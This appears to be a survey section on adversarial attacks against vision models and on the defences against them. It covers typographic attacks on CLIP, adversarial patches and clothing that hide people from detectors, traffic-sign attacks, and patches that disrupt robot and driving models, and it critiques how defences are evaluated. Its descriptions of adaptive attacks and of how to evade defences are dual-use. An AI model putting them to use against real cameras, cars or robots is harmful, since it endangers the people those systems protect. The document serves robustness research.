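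OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, an account of the same work, traces one such error to a single neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs. Written dollar signs activated this neuron and made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Handwriting often works too, so an attacker needs only pen and paper.

### Switching off the heads that read

CLIP's vision model cuts an image into small squares and adds a list of numbers, the class token, which becomes the summary of the image. Units called attention heads pass information from the squares to the class token, and each head gives some squares more weight than others.

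In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that carry information about written text. They first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that make predictions from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted the object from the class token, and another predicted the word written on the image. Accuracy for the object rose gradually from layer to layer. Accuracy for the word was poor in the first half of the network, then rose sharply and exceeded 99% at the last layer.

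The team then added words along the bottom of 10,000 photographs that contained little other text, and gave each head a score:

$$T=\sum_x\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}A_t(x)}{\sum_{t}A_t(x)}$$

$A_t(x)$ is the weight that the head gives to square $t$ of photograph $x$, so the score adds up the share of attention that goes to the text. In the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network.

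A high score shows where a head attends, but not whether it causes errors. The team therefore went down the ranking and switched off one head at a time by setting its contribution to the class token to zero. They kept a head off only if this raised accuracy on attacked images. They stopped when accuracy on clean images had fallen by one percentage point or ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. This left 8 to 29 heads switched off, depending on the model, or at most 10.1% of the total.

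They also gradually reduced the weight that the chosen heads gave to the image, and the attack worked less often as the weight fell. This is strong evidence that the heads help to cause the error, because they changed only the heads and used the same photographs throughout.

For comparison, the team tried a much simpler defence, using a text-detection program to find and blur any writing. The table shows the average accuracy of five CLIP models of different sizes on 100 ImageNet classes.

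| Defence | Images with a wrong word added | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 81.2% |
| Text heads switched off | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Detected text blurred | 76.8% | 81.2% |
| Both | 76.2% | 81.0% |

Blurring worked better than switching off the heads for every model, and doing both did not raise the average further. Knowing that the attack consisted of text was clearly useful, but knowing which heads carried the text added no benefit in this test. However, blurring has to run on every new image, while engineers switch off the heads only once. The test also used printed fonts, which are probably easier to detect than handwriting. Switching off the heads raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on three sets of photographs with handwritten notes, but the team did not report results for blurring on those.

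Switching off these heads also lowered accuracy by 12 to 31 points on a test of recognising words from a short list of options. Accuracy on clean ImageNet images doesn't reflect this loss because few ImageNet classes depend on reading. The defence therefore suits tasks where text is irrelevant, such as classifying skin lesions. On one set of skin photographs, adding misleading text lowered a medical model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the text heads raised it to 81.4%.

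The defence may not protect chat assistants built on CLIP. Many of them use information from the individual image squares as well as the class token, so text in the image can still reach them. Hufe and colleagues also did not test attacks designed to beat the defence.

### Suppressing text features

An attention head may do several jobs, so suppressing individual features is more selective. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features on CLIP's internal activity. They compared each feature's average strength on ImageNet photographs with and without an added word, and selected the features that were much stronger when the word was present. They then added other features with similar directions and set all 495 to zero.

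Accuracy rose from 66% to 72% on one set of handwritten attacks, from 63% to 67% on a second and from 54% to 79% on a third. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points.

The results are less impressive when compared with Defense-Prefix, a defence that doesn't require anyone to interpret what it learns. It uses labelled examples to learn a short addition to CLIP's captions, and scored 73%, 66% and 83% on the same three sets. Joseph and colleagues report beating it on the second set, but that set has only 110 photographs, so a one-point lead is about one photograph. Using both defences together raised accuracy on the third set to 88%, so they seem to correct partly different errors.

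Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, returned to attention heads but used sparse features to choose them. They trained a network that splits the output of each head into its own features, then measured how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another:

$$CS(c)=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

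Here $v_1,\ldots,v_N$ are CLIP's summaries of the $N$ images that activate feature $c$. A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its images look alike, while a feature that responds to lettering scores low because its images may share little except similar words. The team treated a head as a text head if its features' average score was more than one standard deviation below the average for its layer. This method needs no labelled images. A second method measured how much each feature depended on the squares containing text.

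They also tried suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong, meaning that $(\varphi-\mu)/\sigma$ exceeded a threshold, where φ is the size of the head's output, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of φ for that head on clean images. The table shows average accuracy over five CLIP models. The last three columns are for sets of photographs with handwritten notes.

| Defence | Clean images | 1,000 photographs | 180 photographs | 110 photographs |
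|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by image similarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| The same, only when unusually strong | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |
| Heads chosen by dependence on text | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| The same, only when unusually strong | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% |

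The defences based on understanding the model outperformed Defense-Prefix on these attacks in nearly every case. This is one of the clearer practical successes for interpretation, although the comparison leaves out the blurring that beat Dyslexify in the earlier test.

Suppressing heads only when their output was unusually strong provided less protection. It recovered most of the lost accuracy on clean images for heads chosen by image similarity, but little for heads chosen by dependence on text. This method probably doesn't solve the reading problem, because a shop sign would activate a text head just as an attacker's note does.

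### Suppressing a feature only when a patch appears

*Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conditional defence for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The team attacked two such models, π0.5 and SmolVLA, in simulation. For each model they made one adversarial patch, optimised to push the robot's movements away from the correct ones. The patch has no obvious meaning, unlike a written word. It appeared either 3 or 10 times during each run, for ten frames at a time.

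The defence has three parts:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on activity from runs without attacks. Then switch the patch on and off in ten other runs, and choose the feature whose strength most consistently follows the patch.
2. Train a linear probe to estimate the probability that a patch is present, using the model's activity at an earlier layer or the same one.
3. When this probability exceeds a threshold, weaken the chosen feature.

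The last step replaces the activity $h$ with

$$\tilde{h}=h-g\,\lambda\,z\,d$$

where $z$ is the feature's strength and $d$ its direction. The gate $g$ is 1 if the probe detects a patch and 0 otherwise. The setting λ determines how much of the feature to remove. The team chose values of 0.2 to 0.3 in the main attack tests, since removing more lowered the success rate.

They tested each condition on 500 runs. The table shows how often the robot completed its task, with a 95% margin of error for the difference, calculated for this report by treating the runs as independent.

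| Model and attack | No defence | Suppression on detection | Difference in points | Constant suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, patch appears 3 times | 46.8% | 49.2% | +2.4 ± 6.2 | 9.4% |
| π0.5, patch appears 10 times | 26.0% | 32.4% | +6.4 ± 5.6 | 16.2% |
| SmolVLA, patch appears 3 times | 18.6% | 19.6% | +1.0 ± 4.9 | 18.4% |
| SmolVLA, patch appears 10 times | 6.2% | 7.6% | +1.4 ± 3.1 | 4.8% |
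| π0.5, no attack | 54.4% | 54.6% | +0.2 ± 6.2 | 35.2% |
| SmolVLA, no attack | 41.4% | 36.6% | −4.8 ± 6.0 | 19.0% |

For the best result, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.260\times0.740}{500}+\frac{0.324\times0.676}{500}}\approx0.029$$

The true gain could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points. The other three gains are too small to distinguish from chance, as is SmolVLA's loss without an attack. Across four attack tests, luck alone would produce at least one difference as large as the best result about one time in ten. Comparing runs that began from the same position could give a more precise estimate.

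The harm from constant suppression is much clearer. It lowered π0.5's success rate by 19 points when there was no attack, so the chosen feature must also contribute to normal behaviour. Suppressing random features either improved the success rate less than suppressing the chosen one or lowered it. This suggests that following the patch is a useful way to choose a feature, even though nobody has described what the feature represents.

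The team also tried an ordinary, unoptimised picture of a robot gripper as a patch, and it did more damage than the optimised one. When the picture appeared ten times, π0.5 succeeded in only 4.4% of runs without the defence and in 33.6% with it, a gain far too large to be chance. However, the team trained a separate probe on the gripper picture for this test, so the result depends on knowing the attack in advance.

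The probe for the optimised patch may respond to the patch's texture more than to anything specific to the attack. It flagged every frame that contained random noise, but only 5.7% of frames with a white patch and 2.2% of those with a black one. The defence did not help when the patch stayed in view for the whole run, as a sticker on a table might. π0.5's success rate was then 12.4% without the defence and 9.0% with it. Even perfect detection would not have helped, because the defence would have applied suppression constantly.

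### How many alarms would be real

When a patch appeared ten times per run, the probe detected 84.91% of the frames that contained one and gave a false alarm on 0.71% of the frames that didn't. About 96% of its alarms were correct. But these figures imply that roughly 18% of the frames contained a patch, far more than a robot would normally encounter.

If only one frame in 10,000 contained a patch, the share of alarms that were real would be

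$$\frac{0.8491\times0.0001}{0.8491\times0.0001+0.0071\times0.9999}\approx0.012$$

In a million frames, 100 of them attacked, the probe would detect about 85 of the attacked frames and raise about 7,100 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 84 times lower.

How much false alarms matter depends on how the robot responds to them. At ten frames per second, it would have one about every 14 seconds on average, so stopping each time would make it useless. Weakening one feature for a single frame disrupts the robot much less, and π0.5 completed its tasks about as often with the defence as without it. Engineers could also require several alarms in a row before stopping the robot, but this would help less if false alarms came in clusters, for example whenever the camera faced a busy texture.

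### Detectors that look for statistical traces

Many detectors don't rely on a pattern that people can name. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, a detector for models that answer questions about images. It uses a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features and selects the 256 that respond most strongly and widely to attacked images compared with clean ones. For a new image $x$, it calculates how many of these features are active per image token on average:

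$$N(x)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{i=1}^{256}\mathbf{1}\left(a_{i,t}(x)>0\right)$$

$T$ is the set of image tokens, the pieces into which the model divides the image, and $a_{i,t}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at token $t$. SAEgis classifies an image as attacked if its $N(x)$ is higher than that of 98% of a sample of clean images. It needed at least 128 features for stable results, so the attack seems to affect many features rather than activate one with a clear meaning.

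The full version combines features from three layers. When tested on the same attack and type of image used to set it up, it detected 97.0% of attacked images on average, and 97.7% of its alarms were correct. A simpler detector that compared an image's activity with the averages for attacked and clean images did about as well.

SAEgis had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar kinds of images. When set up on medical images, the simpler detector classified nearly all clean everyday photographs as attacked. SAEgis did much better, but in the worst case it still gave false alarms on about 22% of clean photographs, although the threshold was meant to allow only 2%. A detector's false alarm rate on one kind of image may therefore be a poor predictor of its rate on another.

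Detection also depends on the type of attack. In one test, SAEgis was set up with an older attack and tested on a newer one. It detected only 35% of attacked images using features from the layer that connects the vision model to the language model, but 91% using features from the first vision layer. Early layers respond mostly to edges and fine texture, which suggests that different attacks leave similar low-level traces even when their effects deeper in the model differ.

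*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for such traces without using the attacked model. It reduces each image to 51 numbers that describe properties such as the balance of coarse and fine detail, the direction of edges and the distance from a set of normal images. A small classifier then decides whether the image is adversarial. It was at least 97.8% accurate on attacks it had trained on, and between 86.2% and 99.6% accurate on attacks it had not seen. An engineer can find out which measurements led to a decision, but those measurements don't show what the perturbation depicts or why it fools the model.

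The paper also includes a proof that a straight boundary can separate clean images from attacked ones. The proof constructs a boundary between one clean image and its own attacked version, which is possible for any two different points. It does not show that a single boundary works for many images, so support for the method has to come from the experiments. These used equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Even 99.75% accuracy on such a test could still mean a false alarm rate of 0.5%. At that rate, if one image in 10,000 were attacked, only about 2% of alarms would be real.

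### Finding and blurring patches

Attackers often use a visible patch or patterned clothing to hide from an object detector, so a defence can try to find the pattern and cover or blur it. Some methods use a network trained on examples of adversarial patches, while others search for areas with unusually sharp or complex detail. People can usually see what these methods have found, even if they could describe it only as a strange, colourful square.

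Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, look for strong contrast at several scales. Their tool, a wavelet transform, replaces neighbouring values $a$ and $b$ with a scaled sum and a scaled difference:

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}},\qquad\frac{b-a}{\sqrt{2}}$$

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, two pixels of 0.5 have a difference of 0, while pixels of 0.2 and 0.8 have a difference of 0.42 after dividing by √2. Repeating the process on the sums of the pixel pairs measures contrast at coarser scales. The patches and clothing patterns the team tested had much stronger contrast than ordinary parts of photographs at nearly every scale. The defence therefore blurs any area where the contrast exceeds a threshold, then passes the image to an adversarially trained detector.

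False alarms do relatively little harm here. If the defence blurs a boldly striped shirt, the detector can usually still recognise the person from the outline. AP on clean photographs of people stayed at about 96.

The table gives AP for detecting people under attacks designed with knowledge of each defence. All three rows use the same adversarially trained Faster R-CNN. NAPGuard is a network trained to find patches.

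| Defence | Patch held in front of the body | Patch on a T-shirt | Repeated pattern on clothing | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| With NAPGuard | 82.1 | 36.8 | 27.6 | 41.3 |
| With contrast-based blurring | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

NAPGuard helped against patches but made little difference when the pattern covered the clothes, probably because there was no separate square to find. Contrast-based blurring helped in all four cases, even though it uses only the pattern's contrast.

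An attacker could respond by lowering the contrast. Zhang, Chang and colleagues argue that this would leave only small pixel changes, which adversarial training can handle. But they prove only that small pixel changes produce low contrast, and the reverse isn't always true. Recolouring a large area evenly can change every pixel in it greatly while creating contrast only at its edges. Blurring also helped least against the camouflage clothing, whose four fixed colours limit its contrast.

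## Judging whether a fix holds up in the real world

An attacker who knows which pattern a defence looks for, such as high contrast, can try to leave it out. This will fail if the attack needs the pattern, but may work if the pattern is only a by-product of how earlier attackers made their patches.

### Removing the signature from a patch

Liang, Li and Huang (2021), in *We Can Always Catch You*, began by examining the person-hiding patches of Thys and colleagues with Grad-CAM heat maps, which they used to measure how much each pixel supports the answer "person". The patch's pixels often had the highest scores in the image, which was surprising because a patch that hides people should presumably have low scores. They suspect that the patch adds phantom people in front of the real one, which would fit the attraction account of how patches work.

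They used this signature as a defence, with a filter that paints the 15% of pixels with the highest scores grey before the detector sees the image. YOLO missed the person in all 50 test images with a patch, but found the person in 46 of them once the filter was added. With the filter, it also still found everyone in 50 ordinary images.

The team then tried to evade the defense by adjusting the patches to lower their heat-map scores. Some adjustments would have made the person visible again, so they changed a pixel only if the change also helped to hide the person, or if it affected the heat-map score much more than it affected the detector's confidence. They stopped when the patch's total score had fallen by about 70%. The new patches hid people from the defended detector in 28 of 50 images, up from 4, so in at least those 28 cases the signature was not necessary for the patch to work.

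Their second defence instead checks for inconsistency by showing the detector a small region of the image and gradually enlarging it. If the detector finds a person and then stops detecting them as the region grows, something in the added area is probably hiding them. The defence caught 95 of 100 patched images and raised no false alarms on 100 ordinary ones, although a method with a 3% false alarm rate would also raise none in about one in 20 tests of that size.

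None of those patches was designed to beat the second defence. Liang and colleagues argue that it would be hard to beat, because a patch leaves the face or legs uncovered and the detector can recognise a person from those alone. The argument is weaker for clothing, which covers most of the body.

### What an adaptive test requires

An adaptive attack targets the whole system, including the defence. If $T$ is a filter and $f$ is the detector behind it, the attacker can look for a patch δ that minimises

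$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[L_{\text{obj}}\big(f(T(A(x,\delta,t)))\big)\Big]+\lambda\,S(\delta)$$

Here $A$ pastes the patch into photograph $x$ under a random view $t$, and $L_{\text{obj}}$ is the detector's confidence that a person is present. $S$ measures how much of the known pattern the patch contains, and λ sets how strongly the search avoids that pattern. The first term favours patches that still work after filtering, and the second favours patches that the filter won't detect.

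This search can fail even when a successful patch exists. Some defences add randomness or include steps with no useful gradient, so an attack that follows the gradient may not find it. Researchers call this gradient masking. A tester can average the gradient over many random draws, replace the steps that lack a useful gradient with smooth approximations, and also try attacks that need no gradient. The tester can also check the attack itself by removing the limit on the perturbation. The attack should then always succeed, because it could replace the whole picture. If it doesn't, it is too weak to test the defence.

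A tester also has to make new attacks after every round of retraining. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) retrained YOLOv10 on adversarial patches, made new patches against the retrained detector, and repeated this for five rounds. Any patch covers part of the body, so they used plain grey squares as a control. In the simplest version, with one new patch per round, freshly made patches lowered AP by an average of 0.10 more than grey squares did over all rounds. Training on the patches from every earlier round worked better than training only on the newest, but they still concluded that adversarial training alone was not enough. This agrees with the earlier experiment, in which a retrained detector worked against familiar patches but failed on new ones.

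### Eleven patch defences under the same conditions

Defences are hard to compare when each team chooses its own patches and detectors. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences under the same conditions. It used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 kinds of patch, and added these to photographs to create APDE, a dataset of 94,000 images. Two earlier datasets had 1,011 and 9,266 images.

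The table shows AP for detecting people, averaged over all the detectors, and the lowest AP in any test. It leaves out two defences that rely on stricter assumptions about the attack.

| Defence | What it looks for | Average AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | Areas unlike ordinary images, using a generative model | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Areas whose content doesn't fit their surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 |
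| NAPGuard | Patches like those in its training data | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | Sharp changes between neighbouring pixels | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Adyolo | Patches like those in its training data | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | Patches like those in its training data | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | Areas with unusually complex detail | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activity inside the network | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | Areas unlike ordinary images, using a diffusion model | 56.2 | 12.0 |

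The top three are nearly tied on average, but NutNet has the best worst case. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live cameras. It also did worse than many of the others on photographs of 30 printed patches, because it often mistook people for patches.

How accurately a method located patches was a poor predictor of how well it protected people. NutNet protected people best but was only average at locating patches, which NAPGuard did best. Reporting only how well a method finds patches may therefore mislead readers about its value.

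In the adaptive tests, the attacks easily got past SAC, and they got past LGS by making the patch smoother. PAD held up well, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to its large segmentation model making gradients hard to use. They attribute DIFFender's resistance to its randomness. Both explain why a successful patch is hard to find, but a better search might still find one. For Jedi and Zmask, they give the more reassuring explanation that suppressing the complex detail or strong activity these methods look for also made the patches less effective. However, neither method gave much protection to begin with.

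The two defences missing from the table come with a mathematical guarantee that no adaptive attack can break, provided their assumptions about the number and size of patches hold. In a one-patch test on YOLOv3, the better of the two reached an AP of 69.2, compared with 87.4 for NutNet, which has no such guarantee.

### Why natural-looking patches are hard to find

Most defences did little against patches made with image generators, such as the dog-like patches of Hu and colleagues. No defence raised average precision by more than 13.4 points on two kinds of natural-looking patch, whereas the best gain on three conventional kinds was 42.6 points.

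This comparison makes natural-looking patches seem more dangerous than they were. They were harder to find, but they also hid people less often. Without a defence, AP was 34 to 44 with the conventional patches and 71 to 73 with the natural-looking ones, so NutNet had less lost AP to recover for the natural-looking patches. With NutNet running, AP was above 80 for both natural-looking kinds and between 68 and 80 for the others.

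Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking patches and conventional ones. Earlier researchers had thought that natural-looking patches escape detection because their fine detail resembles that of their surroundings. The two kinds did differ in their overall statistics, which were similar among the conventional patches but further from that group for the natural-looking ones. The team concludes that the difficulty comes from the data, because a defence that has learned from garish patches doesn't recognise a patch that looks like a dog.

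To test this, they retrained three defences on APDE and measured the change against seven attacks. AP rose by 15.09 points on average, counting a detection as correct if it overlapped the person's true position by at least half. The 21 results varied widely, with a median gain of 8.0 points and one gain of 67.1, for SAC against a pattern called AdvCloak. The gain averaged 8.1 points for the natural-looking patches, where the explanation would predict the most improvement, and 10.6 for the conventional kinds in the training data. The largest gains, averaging 28.7 points, were against two attacks absent from the training data. This is encouraging, but nobody designed those patches to beat the retrained defences.

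### One set of clothes against nine defences

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World*, suspected that tests with small patches had made defences look better than they were. They first tested this by enlarging an ordinary patch. One defence, which limits unusually strong activity inside the detector, kept average precision (AP) above 53 against patches of the usual size, compared with 37 for an undefended Faster R-CNN. This advantage disappeared when the patches were 1.5 times as wide and designed to defeat the defence.

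The team then covered a whole shirt and trousers with an optimised pattern. In simulation, the undefended detector had an average precision (AP) of 88.5 with random patterns and 0.03 with the optimised one. None of nine defences kept AP above 6, although the team had to design new patterns to defeat two of them.

To beat all nine with one outfit, they optimised a pattern against three detectors together: an undefended one, an adversarially trained one and the one that limits strong activity. In simulation, this pattern brought AP down to 17.2 or lower for every defence. They then had the clothes made and filmed two people turning around in them. The table shows the share of images in which Faster R-CNN missed the wearer.

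| Defence | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Clothes made for three detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD (complex or sharp detail) | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| UDF (a protective frame around the image) | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| LGS | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| APE (unusual internal activity) | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| SAC | 96.1% | 96.1% |
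| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| FNC (limits strong activity) | 95.3% | 98.4% |

Clothes made specifically for the adversarially trained detector hid the wearer in 76.6% of images. A tester who used only the first set of clothes would have missed this and concluded that adversarial training nearly solves the problem. SAC and NAPGuard had exactly the same results as no defence, probably because neither found a patch to remove.

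The simulation also predicted the physical results imperfectly. Jedi ranked first of the nine in simulation but fifth with real clothes. The physical test had only two wearers and no ordinary clothes for comparison, so the exact percentages matter less than the change between the columns.

### A defence whose perturbations looked meaningful

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed that a model will resist attack if the perturbations used to attack it typically make sense to people. Their classifier receives four noisy versions of an image at different resolutions. Its intermediate layers also make predictions, and a voting rule prevents any single overconfident layer from deciding the answer.

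"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" reported a robust accuracy of 71.9% on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, close to the best in the RobustBench ranking. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it reported 48.2%, compared with a previous best of 42.7%. Light adversarial training raised the scores to 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and 51.3% on CIFAR-100.

The figures themselves gave some reason for caution. The CIFAR-10 scores came from only 128 images, so the margin of error is about 8 points. In the paper's results, the same networks also scored lower, at 68.8% and 37.3%, after the second of two attacks. The headline figures seem to come from classifying the attacked images again with new random noise, which can undo an attack.

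An attack turned a pear into two apples by adding an edge down the middle, and a cloud into a snowy mountain. But these perturbations could change a pixel by up to 128 brightness steps, 16 times the budget in the robustness tests. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also got recognisable pictures from undefended classifiers, using the many-resolution search that Fort and Whitaker later applied to CLIP. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence feeds the image in at several resolutions, which may also have made attacks on it tend towards broad shapes.

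*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) found that the defence's randomness and voting rule were masking the gradient. An attack adapted to the defence lowered robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

Those figures are corrected, because the first version of the evaluation had a serious error. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. The perturbation could therefore reach $8n/255$ after $n$ rounds, or 160/255 after 20. The evaluators acknowledged the mistake. With the budget applied correctly, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, using a larger version of the defence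 than the public demonstration the evaluators had tested.

The two sides tested different networks, but both results are far below the original 48% and below the previous best of 42.7%. The defence seems to provide some robustness, though much less than its perturbations and early scores suggested.

Like Bartoldson and colleagues, Fort argues that some successful attacks mislead people too. At a lecture, he showed an altered image of a house that the model labelled a road and an altered image of the sea that it labelled a mountain. The audience, given a short list of classes, agreed with the model. But two examples are too few to tell how common this is, and a short list of options makes agreement easier, as in the experiments with fooling images.

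### Evidence from cars, cameras and robots

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first successful physical attack on a commercial system that reads traffic signs. Later tests suggest that such attacks rarely work on other cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four popular car models against published methods for hiding signs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect, but the other two worked every time, so a particular car can still be highly vulnerable.

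One likely reason for the failures is that many cars remember a sign until they have passed it. To hide the sign, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. To make a false sign appear, it has to succeed only once. If an attack works at each of $n$ moments with probability $q$, and the moments are independent, the chances are

$$P_{\text{hide}}=q^{n},\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-(1-q)^{n}$$

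Suppose an attack hides a sign 70% of the time. If it must work at each of 20 moments, it would succeed overall in only 0.08% of attempts. An attack that creates a false sign 10% of the time, and needs to work only once in those 20 moments, would succeed in 88%. These figures assume that the moments are independent. In practice, a sticker that works in one frame will often work in the next, but the difference remains large.

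Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, found a similar gap in simulation. They printed stop signs with published attacks, measured how often detectors missed them at each distance, and fed those rates into a simulated driving system. The car stopped correctly in every run. Then they redesigned the attacks to work at the distances where the car has to start braking, and the rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70 percentage points. The car's other components had protected it only from attacks that weren't designed to account for them.

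Other parts of a driving system may be easier targets. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an attack in which patterns on the road made a lane-keeping system steer the car out of its lane before a driver could react. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on models that plan a car's path directly from camera images. On a benchmark of recorded drives, one planner came dangerously close to a collision in 22.8% of cases with a patch and 4.9% without.

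For surveillance, researchers have tested printed patches and real clothes, but mostly against publicly available detectors. Commercial cameras might respond differently, as commercial cars did, and a guard watching the screen would still see the person. For robots, the attacks on vision-language-action models described earlier took place in simulation. All of this evidence comes from researchers' tests rather than investigations of real crashes or break-ins.

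### Attacks and ordinary failures

Tests of altered stop signs, like tests of patterned clothes, need a baseline for how often the detector misses unaltered objects. In the stop-sign study, the most effective attack made YOLOv2 miss the sign 71.2% of the time, averaged over distances from 4 to 45 metres. But YOLOv2 can't detect even a normal stop sign from far away. Averaging its results for the normal sign in the same way gives a miss rate of 66.4%, so the attack added less than five percentage points. Between 10 and 15 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the normal one.

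Ordinary failures and attacks also call for different estimates of risk. Engineers can estimate how often fog or darkness causes an error by collecting enough typical images. An attacker looks for a rare image that the model gets wrong and can use it repeatedly, perhaps against every car that runs the same software. Adversarial training did not prevent errors in fog, and a low error rate on typical images is likewise weak evidence that a model will withstand attacks.

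### A checklist for a claimed improvement

1. Define what the attacker can change and what they know about the defence.
2. Measure errors without an attack, and with an unoptimised pattern of the same size in the same place.
3. Compare the method with ordinary adversarial training that uses the same amount of data and computing time.
4. Attack the complete system, including any filter or alarm, and make new attacks after each change to it.
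5. Check for gradient masking. Try attacks that need no gradient, and confirm that an unlimited perturbation always succeeds.
6. Measure the final perturbation against the original image, and ask people whether the true class has changed.
7. If the defence looks for a named pattern, design attacks that avoid it and see how much of their strength they lose.
8. Include kinds of attack that played no part in the design, such as larger patches, full clothing and natural-looking pictures.
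9. Report the worst result as well as the average, the number of images, the margin of error, and how many alarms would be false if attacks were rare.
10. Test the whole car, camera system or robot under realistic conditions, and count what matters there, such as missed stops or collisions.
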